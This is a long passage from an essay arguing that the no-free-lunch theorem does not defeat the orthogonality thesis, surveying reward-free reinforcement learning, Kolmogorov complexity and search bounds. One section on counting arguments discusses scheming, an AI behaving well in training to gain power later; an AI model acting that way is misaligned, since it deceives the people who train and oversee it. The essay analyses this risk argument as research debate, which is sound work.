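1. For each state and step, the agent invents a reward of 1 for being in that state at that step and 0 for anything else, and learns how to get there.
2. It repeatedly picks one of the policies that it has learned, at random, and records what follows each action.
3. It uses these records to estimate the probability of each transition.
4. When a real reward function arrives, it plans in the estimated world.

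Jin and colleagues proved that, with a probability as close to 1 as one likes, a single round of exploration lets the agent compute near-optimal plans for any number of reward functions. "Near-optimal" means that the expected total reward is within ε of the best possible. The number of episodes needed is of the order of

H⁵S²A/ε²,

leaving out logarithms and a term that matters less as ε shrinks. The proof works because the estimated world predicts the total reward of every policy under every reward function to within a small error. Some states are so hard to reach that the agent can't learn about them, but for the same reason they hardly affect the expected reward of any plan.

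The reward function doesn't have to be simple or regular. The guarantee would hold even if the function were filled with random numbers, and the bound has no term for which states the reward favours. Some goals are surely easier than others, but in this setting an agent can know the world well enough for all of them, which is what swapping goals requires.

An agent that must prepare for any goal needs a number of episodes that grows with S², while for one reward function known in advance the number grows with S. With a known goal, the agent needs to learn only how good each action is for that goal. To be ready for any goal, it has to learn how likely each action is to lead to each state. *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration* (Ridel and Cohen, 2026) proves that the extra factor of S is unavoidable in worlds whose transition probabilities can change from step to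 step. The optimal rate there is H³S²A/ε², up to constants and logarithms. If the reward will come from a list of moderate size that the agent has in advance, the rate falls to H³SA/ε², the same as for a single known reward. The extra factor comes from not knowing the goal during exploration, so it doesn't apply to an agent that has had one goal from the start, however strange that goal is.

The result has serious limits. Even in a tiny world with 100 states, four actions and ten steps per episode, the formula H³S²A/ε² gives 40 million episodes for an allowed error of one point out of ten. The real world has far too many states for any agent to visit them all. The proof also assumes that the same action in the same state has the same odds of each outcome in every episode, which is the kind of uniformity Hume questioned.

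In larger worlds, an agent has to generalize from states it has seen to states it hasn't. *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL* (2022) considers worlds described linearly by d known features. The number of episodes needed then depends on d instead of S, and being ready for any reward no longer takes extra episodes as far as the dependence on d is concerned. But guarantees for linear worlds assume that the rewards are linear in the same features, as Steier (2026) points out in *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, so random rewards would no longer qualify.

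### Systems that accept a reward function

Researchers now train neural networks on the same principle and call them behaviour foundation models. *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2026) defines them as models that let an agent produce near-optimal policies for any given reward function with little or no further computation. The network trains without rewards, learning how often each of many policies would visit each state. Given a reward function, the system converts it into a short list of numbers and looks up the matching policy. *Soft Forward-Backward Representations for Zero-shot Reinforcement Learning with General Utilities* (2026) restates Touati and Ollivier's theorem that one version of this method yields an optimal policy for every bounded reward function if the network has learned its task exactly.

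Real networks learn it only approximately, so some goals fare worse than others. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) points out that the usual way of turning a reward into a list of numbers finds the closest match the model can express, which needn't lead to the best policy. *Tackling the Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning Loss Directly* (2025) recommends choosing the model's features to suit the likely tasks, if designers know what those are. This is the best evidence here for the objector, because a system of limited size can't represent every goal equally well. But the designers chose which goals to favour, and others could train a network of the same size with features that suit paperclips.

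These systems also show where premise 1 does hold. Bagot (2026), in *Exploration and Online Transfer with Behavioral Foundation Models*, notes that they need to be given a description of the reward, in the form of a set of states with their rewards. If the reward is a black box, such as the reactions of a user, the agent has to act and observe the rewards it gets. Bagot proposes using the model's own policies for this exploration, so that what it already knows about the world helps it find the rewards. Such an agent doesn't know what it will be rewarded for and has to search, whereas the pi calculator and the paperclip maximizer start out knowing what they want.

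## The assumption that every goal is equally likely

The theorem doesn't cover an agent that starts out knowing what it wants. Even if a critic found a way to include such agents, the argument would still need premise 3, that a general-purpose agent would have to beat random search on an average that weights every objective function equally. *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) argues from the no-free-lunch theorem for learning that "general learning" makes sense only relative to some distribution of tasks. That seems right, but it doesn't follow that the distribution should be uniform, and the goals that dominate a uniform average are very strange.

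### A goal made by rolling dice

In *The No Free Lunch theorem for dummies*, AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes explains the uniform distribution with a die. Someone secretly rolls the die once for each input and writes the results in a table, and that table is the function.

To make a goal this way, we roll the die once for every possible arrangement of the world, and the number is how much the agent values that arrangement. The agent might give the highest value to a world without malaria in which a certain teacup is on a certain table, and the lowest to the same world with the teacup an inch to the left. Moving a chair could reverse that preference, so the agent doesn't care about teacups as such.

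Such a goal also takes an enormous amount of space to write down. Suppose the world had only 50 yes-or-no features, such as whether it is raining in Lima. It would have 2^50 possible arrangements, about 1.1 quadrillion. A yes-or-no goal marks each arrangement as acceptable or not, so writing out the full table takes 2^50 bits, or about 141 terabytes. Each extra feature doubles the size of the table. With 300 features, it would have about 2 × 10^90 entries, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe.

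Some tables have much shorter descriptions. "No rain in Lima" settles all 2^50 entries in four words. But a simple count shows that almost no tables are like this. A table with n entries is one of 2^n possible tables, and each needs a description of its own. There are fewer than 2^(n−k+1) strings of at most n − k bits, so there aren't enough short descriptions to go around. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, state the result as

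P(K(x) ≤ n − k) ≤ 2^(1−k),

where K(x) is the Kolmogorov complexity of x, the length of the shortest program that produces it. For k = 100, this means that fewer than one table in 10^29 can be shortened by even 100 bits out of 141 terabytes. An agent with noticeably less memory than that can't hold a typical goal, however cleverly it encodes the goal.

The orthogonality thesis doesn't cover such goals, because they fall under the exceptions that Bostrom and Armstrong allow. In a world with a few hundred features, a uniform average over goals gives nearly all its weight to these exceptions.

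A critic could reply that an agent can have a goal without storing it. It might want whatever a table in some warehouse marks as acceptable. That description is short even though the goal has no pattern. If the agent can read the table, it isn't searching blindly. If it can only try options and learn whether each one is marked acceptable, the theorem does apply, and on average over all such tables no agent beats random search. This is a real but small exception to the thesis taken literally, and the table for 300 features would be too large to fit in any warehouse.

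A list of locations for every atom in the universe, which the LessWrong commenter who started this dispute gave as an example of a typical goal, is very untypical. It picks out a single arrangement, and specifying it takes only 50 bits in the 50-feature world. A typical yes-or-no goal accepts almost exactly half of all arrangements. Half of all yes-or-no goals accept any given arrangement, so random actions satisfy a typical goal about half the time. The goals that dominate the uniform average are therefore easy to satisfy, even though they are too big to store.

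The commenter could respond by averaging over the atom-by-atom goals alone. All black-box methods tie on those too, and the goals are small enough to store, so the argument from memory doesn't help. What helps there is that the agent can read which arrangement it wants. (The next section comes back to goals with a single target.)

### Counting the sets on which all methods tie

Another popular argument that the theorem's conditions don't hold in practice is that very few sets of functions are closed under permutation. When the functions in a set are equally likely, all methods perform equally well only if the set has this property. Igel and Toussaint give a formula for the number of such sets in *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*.

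The earlier example had three points that could each score 0 or 1. Reshuffling the scores never changes how many 1s there are, so the eight functions fall into four groups, with zero, one, two or three 1s. A closed set contains either all of a group or none of it, which gives 2^4 − 1 = 15 non-empty closed sets. Eight functions can form 255 non-empty sets, so one in 17 is closed. With eight points instead of three, there are nine groups and 511 non-empty closed sets out of 2^256 − 1 non-empty sets, so about one in 2^247 is closed.

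I don't think we can conclude that the set of goals we care about almost certainly isn't closed just because few possible sets are. McDermott (2019), in *When and Why Metaheuristics Researchers Can Ignore "No Free Lunch" Theorems*, agrees that researchers can usually ignore the theorem, but he rejects this argument for it. The argument works only if the set of interesting problems was picked at random from all possible sets, and it wasn't. He quotes Whitley and Watson's remark that under such a draw any particular set is vanishingly unlikely, including any set of real applications. He makes the same complaint about Igel and Toussaint's proof that a randomly chosen distribution over functions has probability zero of making all methods perform equally well. A defender of orthogonality who objects to weighting all goals equally can't consistently rely on an argument that does the same with sets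 of goals.

It is more convincing to name a regularity that the functions have. Igel and Toussaint show that a limit on steepness is enough to keep a set of functions from being closed under reshuffling. Suppose some people give both one-star and five-star ratings to cookies, but nobody's rating jumps from one star to five when the recipe changes by a gram of sugar. Reshuffling a person's ratings could give one star and five stars to recipes that differ by only a gram of sugar. Nobody has those tastes, so the set isn't closed.

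This is plausible for cookies but not for all goals. The agent that wants its dial to read 271828 goes from complete success to complete failure when one digit changes. Even when a set isn't closed, it follows only that some methods differ on some measure. Igel and Toussaint call this the possibility of a "Free Appetizer".

### Whether a regular world restricts goals

In the LessWrong thread, the commenter argued that physics doesn't restrict what an agent might value. The reader who had called the theorem irrelevant replied that the assignment of values to arrangements won't be random in our world, but didn't say why.

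One reason is that an agent has to get its goal from something in the world, such as a genome, a training run or a programmer, and all of these have limited time and memory. None of them could produce a patternless table with 2^300 entries. Premise 3 is about agents, and physics restricts which tables an agent can have as its goal, even though the commenter is right that every such table exists as a mathematical object.

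The orthogonality thesis can still be true even though some goals are impossible, because it is about whether *intelligence* restricts goals. Limited memory restricts the goals of stupid agents at least as much as those of clever ones, so it gives no reason to expect greater intelligence to narrow the range.

Shapira replied with his comparison between goal-complete agents and universal computers. He said that most Turing machines output something like 10^100 digits in a nearly random order, which no computer on Earth can do. We still call a laptop a general-purpose computer because it can run the programs that people could actually write and store.

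The commenter rejected the parallel because optimization comes in degrees, whereas a computation has a correct output. A machine that tries random actions forever will eventually hit any goal state, so the concept depends on what counts as steering the world "effectively". Shapira agreed that a very slow or very weak agent would be a degenerate case of his concept. This leaves goal-completeness vague, which is a fair criticism. But premise 3 needs a specific standard, success averaged uniformly over all functions, and the vagueness of Shapira's standard is no reason to adopt that one.

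### Wolpert's defence

Wolpert argues that showing the uniform distribution is wrong achieves less than many people think. He doesn't believe that all problems are equally likely, and he warns against reading the theorems as a claim that they are. He uses the uniform distribution as a tool for comparing methods. He and Macready had already warned that the structure of the problems helps only if somebody knows what it is and builds it into the method.

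Wolpert supports this with a second no-free-lunch result. In the example with eight functions, a distribution is a list of eight probabilities that add up to 1. Some lists give more probability to functions that rise from left to right, and others to functions that fall. Wolpert averages over all possible lists, counting them equally. By symmetry, each function then has an average probability of 1/8, as in the original theorem, so all methods perform equally well on average. If one method does better than another under some distributions, it does worse by the same total amount under the rest.

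Experience doesn't get around this, for the reason Hume gave. Suppose, Wolpert says, that Professor Smith's search algorithms have outperformed Professor Jones's on most problems so far. There are as many possible universes in which the pattern reverses as ones in which it continues, even if Jones only ever submits random search. (He declines to discuss what this implies for tenure decisions.)

Some theorists claim to have refuted the no-free-lunch theorems by using a distribution that favours functions with short descriptions. Wolpert replies that they have assumed a particular distribution and shown that methods differ under it, which the theorems allow. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) makes the related criticism that learning theory requires a non-uniform starting point but gives no guidance on choosing one, leaving the choice to human designers.

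Wolpert's average over distributions weights them all equally, which is no better motivated than weighting all functions equally. He could accept this and still ask for a justification that assumes nothing about the world. I don't see how anyone could give one, but an agent whose assumptions fit the world is capable without it.

McDermott thinks general-purpose search methods probably do fit a particular distribution of problems, although nobody has written down what that distribution is. Researchers keep and vary the methods that work and drop the ones that don't, which gradually builds knowledge about the problems people care about into the methods. He quotes English's remark that "hammers contain information about the distribution of nail-driving problems".

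McDermott also corrects the common idea that a method that does well in one application must do badly in another. Roughly speaking, some functions guide a search toward good solutions, some mislead it, and by far the most provide no guidance. A method can do well on both vehicle routing and logic puzzles if it does badly on misleading functions that nobody needs to optimize.

### Do neural networks fit the world?

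Goldblum and colleagues looked for this kind of fit in neural networks. They first checked whether real data resemble the theorem's random data, whose labels wouldn't compress. They trained networks on several tables of data and two collections of images, then used the networks' predictions to compress the correct labels. The compressed labels mostly took up far less space than the originals, even counting the space for the network itself.

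Goldblum and colleagues then tested whether one kind of network suits very different data. They turned tables about ad clicks, airline delays and other subjects into images, with one pixel per column, and gave them to small networks designed for vision. These networks are designed for images in which neighbouring pixels are related. That was not true here, but the networks still did well. The researchers attribute this almost entirely to a preference for simple functions. They found the same preference in the language model GPT-3, which gave exponentially lower probabilities to number sequences that needed longer formulas. Even untrained GPT-2 models with random weights produced simple sequences much more often than complicated ones.

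These experiments show that networks are biased toward simple functions and that they learn well, but the bias might not be why they learn well. Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor* by varying the bias. Their networks learned yes-or-no functions of seven yes-or-no features, a much smaller version of the 50-feature world. Seven features have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2^128 functions, about 3 × 10^38. Each network was trained on the correct answers for 64 combinations and had to predict the other 64. About 2 × 10^19 functions fit the first 64 answers perfectly, so the data alone didn't determine which one the network should choose.

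Mingard and colleagues compared three learners:

- a network with a strong preference for simple functions
- the same kind of network with a weaker preference, which they produced by drawing its initial weights from a wider range
- a learner with no preference, which picked at random from all the functions that fit

The third learner did no better than chance. On simple targets, the first network made far fewer mistakes than the second. Its advantage shrank as the targets became more complex, and on very complex targets both networks did badly.

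The second network was still about 10^25 times more likely to start out computing one of the simplest functions than an average one. But each extra bit of complexity doubles the number of functions. In the first network, each extra bit also roughly halved the probability of any particular function, which cancelled out the doubling. In the second, the probability fell more slowly, so the network was more likely to start out computing some complex function than a simple one, because there are so many complex functions.

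Mingard and colleagues point out that all three learners do equally badly when averaged over all possible targets. Yet the first network learned a range of simple functions from half of the data. This is the clearest evidence I know of against premise 3, because it shows that a learner can be very good at learning and still score no better than random guessing on the uniform average.

In an earlier version of the paper, *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?* (2023), Mingard, Rees and colleagues report a similar pattern for images. Networks with a weaker bias toward simplicity were worse at recognizing handwritten digits and everyday objects. For the digits, the difference shrank when they replaced a quarter or half of the training labels with wrong ones, which makes the target more complex. They also acknowledge that simplicity is only one of many biases and that much of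 the progress in models such as GPT-4 probably came from other biases.

More recent work mostly disputes how general the fit is. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) calls the finding interesting but denies that it brings networks close to a universal learner, because any real predictor must use a particular computable measure of simplicity, and any such measure builds in restrictive assumptions. The measure in this case resembles a popular compression algorithm. *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks* (2025) examines different types of image task separately instead of assuming that a bias toward simplicity helps with all of them. The bias can also do harm. *Sometimes less is more* (2026) describes a result from earlier in 2026 that transformers, the networks behind today's language models, are so strongly biased toward simplicity that they fail to learn from certain specially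 constructed noisy datasets.

None of this hurts the orthogonality thesis, which needs a match with only one world.

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) raises the possibility that simple models work partly because of how people classify things, collect data and assemble datasets, not only because of the world itself. If so, networks might be fitted to human categories, and perhaps to human purposes, which would make them less useful to an agent with alien goals. I expect this is partly true for photographs with human labels. But Mingard and colleagues also cite the success of neural networks on a broad range of scientific problems, which they think reflects something deep about the structure of nature. An agent that wanted paperclips would need to understand nature too.

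These experiments are evidence that a learner can form accurate beliefs about the world without doing well in every possible world. They did not measure what agents value, and whether the goals themselves are simple is a separate question.

### Counting dangerous goals

Some defenders of the orthogonality thesis also argue that most possible goals would lead a superintelligence to harm humans, so an AI will probably end up with a harmful goal. If "most" means most when all goals count equally, this argument weights goals the same way premise 3 does. Someone who dismisses patternless goals as irrelevant in reply to the no-free-lunch theorem can't consistently count them as evidence of danger.

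*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Belrose and Pope, 2024) attacks a version of this argument that concerns scheming, in which an AI behaves well during training to gain power later. According to that version, training will probably produce a schemer because many different goals could motivate one, while a well-behaved AI needs fairly specific goals. Belrose and Pope parody this reasoning by applying it to a network that learned to add four-digit numbers from 992 examples. A table could list any answer for each of the 100 million possible pairs of numbers, and almost all the tables that agree with the 992 examples are wrong about nearly all the other pairs. The counting argument implies that the network should have failed on new sums, but networks trained this way do generalize.

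They argue that both arguments assume equal probabilities without a reason. The May 2026 post *counting arguments in ai safety* makes a similar point with Bertrand's paradox. The probability that a random chord of a circle is longer than the side of an equilateral triangle inscribed in the circle is 1/3 if you choose two random endpoints, 1/2 if you choose a random point along a radius, and 1/4 if you choose a random midpoint. "Random" has no definite meaning until someone specifies how the chord is chosen, and the same is true for a random goal.

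The best replies to Belrose and Pope's essay don't assume that every goal is equally likely. One commenter argues that counting programs and favoring simple ones amount to the same thing, because a short specification leaves many bits free and so is shared by many complete programs. Weighting by simplicity correctly predicts that networks will generalize, but the commenter thinks it still gives harmful goals far more weight than helpfulness. Another commenter says that on any reasonable weighting, most goals that fit the training data aren't the ones we want.

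This version passes the consistency test, but it may prove too much. A third commenter asks why the same reasoning doesn't rule out image classifiers and helpful chatbots, which also depend on training to pick the right generalization from a vast number of wrong ones. The commenter cites an agent in a video game where a coin always lay at the right-hand edge. The agent learned to run to the right instead of fetching the coin. Moving the coin in just a couple of percent of training episodes fixed this, although countless strange goals would also have fitted those episodes.

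I think that a weighted count is some evidence of danger, as the 2026 post also concedes, but that the main task is to show that the weights match how training produces goals. Calling a weighting "reasonable" doesn't show this, for the reason Wolpert gives about search methods.

The test also applies to critics of orthogonality. Belrose and Pope reject equal weights, but they quote with approval a passage from *Orthogonality is expensive* which presents the inefficiency of swappable goals as a consequence of the no-free-lunch theorem. A uniform average over goals can't establish that inefficiency, so they would need arguments from memory and computation, like those elsewhere in the same passage.

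The orthogonality thesis doesn't require assigning probabilities to goals, because it is a claim about which agents are possible, not which are likely. Belrose and Pope put the chance that scheming will emerge spontaneously in future AI systems at perhaps 0.1 percent or less. Even if they are right, Bostrom could still be right about orthogonality.

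## Whether it is enough that real goals are simple

An agent can hold only goals that fit in its memory, and almost none of the goals in a uniform average do. A defender of orthogonality can make this reply precise by using a distribution that favors simple functions instead of the uniform one. If clever search beat random search by a wide margin under that distribution, premise 3 would have used the wrong average. Clever search does do better, but the proven results are weaker than a defender might hope.

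### Weighting functions by their shortest programs

An object's Kolmogorov complexity is the length of the shortest program that produces it. This length depends on the programming language, but only up to a constant, because a translator program of fixed length can convert one language into another.

For an objective function f, let K(f) be the length of the shortest program that prints its whole table of scores, given X and Y. The universal distribution gives f the probability

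m(f) = c · 2^(−K(f)),

where c makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each extra bit of complexity halves a function's probability. (For technical reasons, no program may be the beginning of another program.)

Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter (2016) argue in *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* that the universal distribution is a better starting point than the uniform distribution. If some unknown computer program generated the function, it seems natural to treat programs even-handedly, rather than tables of scores. Feeding coin tosses to a universal computer as a program produces each function with a probability within a constant factor of m(f). The universal distribution also matches Occam's razor. If a simple polynomial fits the first hundred scores, the universal distribution makes the next score likely to fit too, whereas the uniform distribution makes every possible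 next score equally likely.

"Universal" means favoring no type of structure over another. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) argues that general learning needs only the assumption that the environment has some structure, without saying which type. Wolpert's complaint that this is still an assumption about the world applies, but the assumption is much weaker than, for instance, the assumption that scores vary smoothly.

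### Breaking the tie

Streeter (2003), in *Two Broad Classes of Functions*, proved that a limit on description length is enough to keep methods from all tying. Suppose there are 2^20 points, about a million, and each scores 0 or 1. The function that gives 1 to every odd-numbered point has a very short program. Reshuffling its scores can produce about 2^1,048,566 different functions, but there are fewer than 2^1,000,001 programs of up to a million bits, so nearly all the reshufflings need longer programs. The set of functions with programs of up to a million bits therefore contains the odd-number function but not all its reshufflings, which means the set isn't closed under permutation.

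Streeter's theorem limits program length, but for candidate solutions of 32 bytes and scores of one byte, the limit is 9 × 10^77 bits. That is about one bit for every hundred atoms in the universe, so no physical agent could store a longer goal.

The same kind of counting works for the universal distribution. A function with a k-bit program has a probability of at least 2^(−k), and at most 2^k functions can be that probable, or the total would exceed 1. The odd-number function has far more than 2^k reshufflings, so some of them must be less probable than the function itself. By Igel and Toussaint's condition, the methods can't all tie.

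Streeter acknowledges that he has not shown that any method beats random search or going down a list, or that methods differ on a measure anyone would use.

### How much better a search can do

Everitt and colleagues used a measure that people do care about, the number of evaluations needed to find the maximum. They proved that methods differ on this measure too if the search space is large enough.

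Their proof relies on the fact that some positions are easier to describe than others. "The first point on the list" is a short description however long the list is, but at least half the points on a list of 2^20 need about 20 bits or more. Suppose a search has found only 0s, and the only points left are the first one and a few with no short description. The first point is then much more likely to hold a 1 than any of the others. A method that copies random search but tries the first point next in this situation will need fewer evaluations on average. So random search is not the best method under the universal distribution.

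Everitt and colleagues also proved that the advantage is limited. For any search method that a computer can run, the expected number of evaluations is at least a fixed fraction of the number of points in the search space.

This is because, for any method, we can write a program that simulates it on every possible function, then prints one on which it does as badly as possible. That function's only top score is at the last point the method tries. The program consists of the method's code and some fixed instructions, so it doesn't get longer as the search space grows. The method's worst case is therefore a simple function, and that function's probability never drops below a fixed level. The shorter the method's code, the higher that level is.

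The theorem also covers other measures, but it sets a significant limit only if the worst possible result gets worse as the space grows. Suppose we measure how far an agent falls short of the top score after a thousand evaluations, on a scale from 0 to 1. The shortfall can't exceed 1 however large the space is, so the theorem implies only that the average shortfall is above some constant, which may be tiny. This result does little to limit an agent that wants a good plan but doesn't insist on the best one.

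### Needle functions

The limit on finding the maximum holds even for methods that no computer could run. The proof uses needle functions, which score 1 at a single point and 0 everywhere else. With 2^20 points, describing a needle function takes 20 bits for the needle's location, plus a fixed number of bits to say that it is a needle function. But each 0 rules out only one point. Igel and Toussaint's formula gives an average of (2^20 + 1)/2 evaluations, or about 524,000, for every method.

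Needle functions are the reverse of typical yes-or-no functions, which are very long to describe but easy to satisfy.

The remaining step is to show that needles get enough weight under the universal distribution to affect the average. Say it takes r bits to specify that a function is a needle function. Then each needle function has a complexity of at most log₂|X| + r, so

m(f) ≥ 2^(−r)/|X|.

There are |X| needle functions, so together they have a probability of at least 2^(−r), however large the space is. Now let T(f) be the number of evaluations that some method needs on f. Leaving out every function that isn't a needle can only lower the average, so

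Σ m(f) · T(f) ≥ 2^(−r) · (|X| + 1)/2.

If r were ten, needles would have at least a thousandth of the total probability. They would add about 512 evaluations to the average for 2^20 points and over 500,000 for 2^30 points.

This is an instance of a general property called dominance. For any computable distribution, the universal distribution gives every function at least a fixed fraction of the probability that the computable distribution gives it. This is usually considered a strength, because the universal distribution never rules out a computable pattern. But dominance also means that the universal distribution gives a fixed share of its weight to every class of hard problems with a short description.

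### An average that depends on rare disasters

Everitt and colleagues warn against overstating these limits, because the constants may be very small. If a method's code is 100 bits long, its constant is on the order of 2^(−100). With 2^20 points, the theorem guarantees only that the search takes at least 2^(−80) evaluations, which is true of any search. The theorem also allows one method to need to search a far smaller fraction of the space than another.

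The caveat is less reassuring for an agent that makes long plans. A plan of 130 yes-or-no choices has 2^130 versions, which raises the guaranteed minimum to 2^30, or over a billion evaluations. But this minimum comes from a single function with a probability of about 2^(−100), and the agent might find the best plan almost at once for nearly all the other functions.

*A No Free Lunch Result for Optimization and Its Implications* (Smith, 2009) discusses a similar problem with averages, the St. Petersburg paradox. A player tosses a coin until it lands tails and wins $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. The average prize is infinite, but few people would pay even $25 to play, because the average depends on long runs of heads that nobody expects to see. Smith suggests ignoring probabilities of 2^(−128), the chance of guessing a 128-bit encryption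 key on the first try, since governments already trust their secrets to such keys. A probability of 2^(−100) is larger than that, but still far too small to affect what we should expect of an actual agent.

Smith's own theorem concerns rules for choosing between two search algorithms after a series of trial runs. Averaged over all pairs of algorithms that fit the trial results, every rule does equally well. Smith then defends the rule of choosing an algorithm if it wins all 370 runs from random starting points, and tossing a coin otherwise. An algorithm that does worse from at least 24 percent of starting points has less than a 2^(−128) chance of such a streak. Both results can hold because two algorithms picked at random would almost never produce such a streak. Smith uses cryptography only as a standard for which risks to ignore.

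### Why simplicity helps more with prediction

Simplicity is much more useful to a learner that has to predict labels than to a searcher that has to find a maximum. In *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) study prediction problems like the oatmeal example. They first show that, under the universal distribution, some method gets fewer than half of the unseen labels wrong on average. They call this result "extremely weak", since it comes from little more than predicting 1 when every label so far has been 1.

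Their main result is about a learner that picks the simplest function consistent with the labels it has seen. Suppose there are n points and a random fraction θ of them have known labels. If θ is small and n is large, the share of the remaining labels that the learner gets wrong is at most about

2K(f)/(nθ).

If 100,000 of a million points are labelled and the function takes 500 bits to describe, this is 1 percent. The formula omits constants that might double this figure. No comparable guarantee exists for finding the maximum, as the needles show.

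The labelled points have to be a fair sample. Lattimore and Hutter's example has 16 points, the four-digit strings of 0s and 1s, and each point's label is its first digit. A learner that sees only the eight strings beginning with 0 will probably conclude that every label is 0 and get the other eight wrong. If coin tosses decide which strings it sees, it will very likely find the right rule. (With so few points the choice of programming language also matters, so the example is only an illustration.)

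A learner that guesses 0 everywhere on a needle function is wrong at only one point in a million, but that point is the one a searcher has to find. Everitt and colleagues mention that search is also difficult because a searcher has to divide its evaluations between learning about the function and trying the points that already look best.

This difference favours an agent that can read its goal, because it then mostly has to learn to predict which plans lead to which outcomes.

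### Simple functions that look random

Lattimore and Hutter's learner is incomputable because no program can find the shortest description of everything. They suggest approximating it with ordinary compression programs. Such programs find many patterns, but cryptographers design functions whose patterns no practical program should be able to find.

To make a simple function whose scores look random, choose a secret 128-bit key and let the score of point number x be the first eight bits of the encrypted version of x. The function's complexity is at most 128 bits plus the length of the encryption program. Anyone with the key can compute any score quickly, but without it the scores look random. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) points out that the machine-learning library JAX produces its random numbers in much the same way, by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on.

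Finzi and colleagues prove a result about pseudorandom generators, programs that stretch a short random key into a long string that no efficient test can tell from a random one. ("Efficient" means that running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key's length.) If the key has k bits and the string has n, the string's complexity is at most about k, but to an efficient observer it contains nearly n bits of randomness and almost no structure to learn.

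Suppose an efficient search method found high scores noticeably faster on encrypted functions than on random ones. Someone could then run the method on an unknown function and use its speed to test whether the function was encrypted. If the encryption is secure, no such test exists. (Finzi and colleagues make the same argument about the speed of a sorting program.) So efficient methods do about as well on encrypted functions as on random ones, where they all tie. The no-free-lunch result therefore holds approximately for a large set of functions that are all simple.

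A searcher with unlimited computing power could find the top score of an encrypted function in very few evaluations. It could look at a few dozen scores, try all 2^128 keys until one fitted, and calculate where the top score was. Real searchers can't do this because they lack the computing time, which the 1997 theorem doesn't count. On a needle function, even a searcher with unlimited computing power could do no better than try the points one by one.

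All this depends on the conjecture that one-way functions exist, which are functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. *Learning with Simulators* (2026) describes a result by Hirahara and Nanashima that sequences generated by any time-limited process are learnable under certain assumptions, most notably that one-way functions don't exist. If they do exist, as cryptographers believe, a defender of orthogonality can't argue that a goal is easy to pursue just because it has a short description.

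### Structure that guides a search

Everitt and colleagues conclude that search needs another criterion of difficulty, but are unsure what it should look like. The most exact recent proposal is in *The program is still there* (Silva, 2026), which studies searches for a program that generates a given sequence. Each candidate program leaves some choices open, and its score is the number of terms it gets right. Silva defines the coupling width as the largest number of choices that must all change together before the score changes.

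One of Silva's examples works like a row of 20 switches with a hidden correct setting. The switches are divided into blocks, and the score shows how many blocks, counting from the left, are entirely right. If each block has κ switches, the best possible method needs an average of

1 + (20/κ) · (2^κ − 1)/2

evaluations to find the setting.

| Switches per block | Average evaluations |
| --- | --- |
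| 1 | 11 |
| 2 | 16 |
| 5 | 63 |
| 10 | 1,024 |
| 20 | about 524,000 |

With one switch per block, the score reveals the first wrong switch each time. About ten switches start out wrong, so the search finishes after about ten corrections. With all 20 switches in one block, the score doesn't change until every switch is correct, which makes this a needle function. In every row, it takes about 20 bits to specify the hidden setting, so the functions are about equally simple. They differ in how much the score reveals about partial success.

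In Silva's version with programs, a searcher that reads the sequence can work out each hidden choice with a few arithmetic operations. It can therefore find the program quickly even when all 20 choices are coupled. An agent that can read its goal has the same advantage.

Silva also proves that, under certain conditions, each bit of knowledge about a problem built into a search method can at most halve the number of candidates left to try. This makes precise Wolpert and Macready's warning that structure helps only if somebody builds it into the method. These are worst-case results, and many targets are easier. Silva's system found generating programs for 61 percent of 3,914 sequences, or 29 percent after removing duplicates.

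Smoothness is a more familiar type of helpful structure. Streeter points out that if all search methods perform equally well, two designs that share 98 percent of their genes must differ in score, on average, as much as two that share only 2 percent, which is hard to believe of living things or machines. He cites a proof by Christensen and Oppacher that a simple algorithm beats random search if nearby points tend to have similar scores. Igel and Toussaint show that methods also no longer perform equally well if the number of local optima, the points where a climbing search gets stuck, is limited, though this alone doesn't make a search easy.

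Researchers who use language models to design solutions have begun to list the conditions under which their methods should work. *A Hybrid Nested Harness for Decoupling Structure and Parameters in LLM-Driven Optimization* (2026) describes a method in which a language model proposes the overall structure of a solution and an ordinary optimizer tunes its numbers. The paper predicts an advantage on problems where the structure and numbers are nearly separable, good structures resemble the model's training data, tuning makes a real difference, and evaluations take little time or compute. Where these conditions fail, it predicts that the method will only match others, and it reports several such cases. The language model also receives detailed feedback instead of just scores, so it isn't doing black-box search in the strict sense.

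Nobody has yet turned such lists into a general theory. *From Performance to Understanding* (2025) calls for research on narrower and more structured classes of problems, but concedes that imposing structure in practice is not straightforward. Exhaustive experiments are feasible only for very small problems. Sroka studied all 2^24 (about 17 million) yes-or-no functions on the orderings of four items, but five items would have meant studying 2^120.

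A defender of orthogonality therefore has to show more than that real goals are simple. If an agent can't work out from its goal and its knowledge of the world what would satisfy the goal, it has to rely on the scores it gets for the plans it tries. Those scores can guide it if the goal is smooth, has separable parts or gives credit for partial success. An agent of any intelligence would fail at a goal that only one exact plan satisfies if it got no sign of progress and could recognize the plan only by trying it.

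The goals in arguments about AI risk allow steady progress. A factory that makes slightly more paperclips is slightly better by the paperclip maximizer's standard, and improving its furnaces helps even if its wire cutters stay the same. An AI that calculates digits of pi also makes progress with each new digit. By this test, making paperclips is an easier goal than many human ambitions, such as proving a theorem, where a nearly correct proof may be worth nothing.

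## Whether the objection would also rule out human intelligence and evolution

People prove theorems, run bakeries, fight malaria and break into safes, all with much the same kind of brain. If the no-free-lunch theorem ruled out general-purpose agents, it would seem to rule out people too. Since people exist, the objection to orthogonality must go wrong somewhere. This kind of reply is called a charge of proving too much. An argument that would also establish something plainly false can't be sound, even if nobody has found the faulty step.

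### The brain as a physical system

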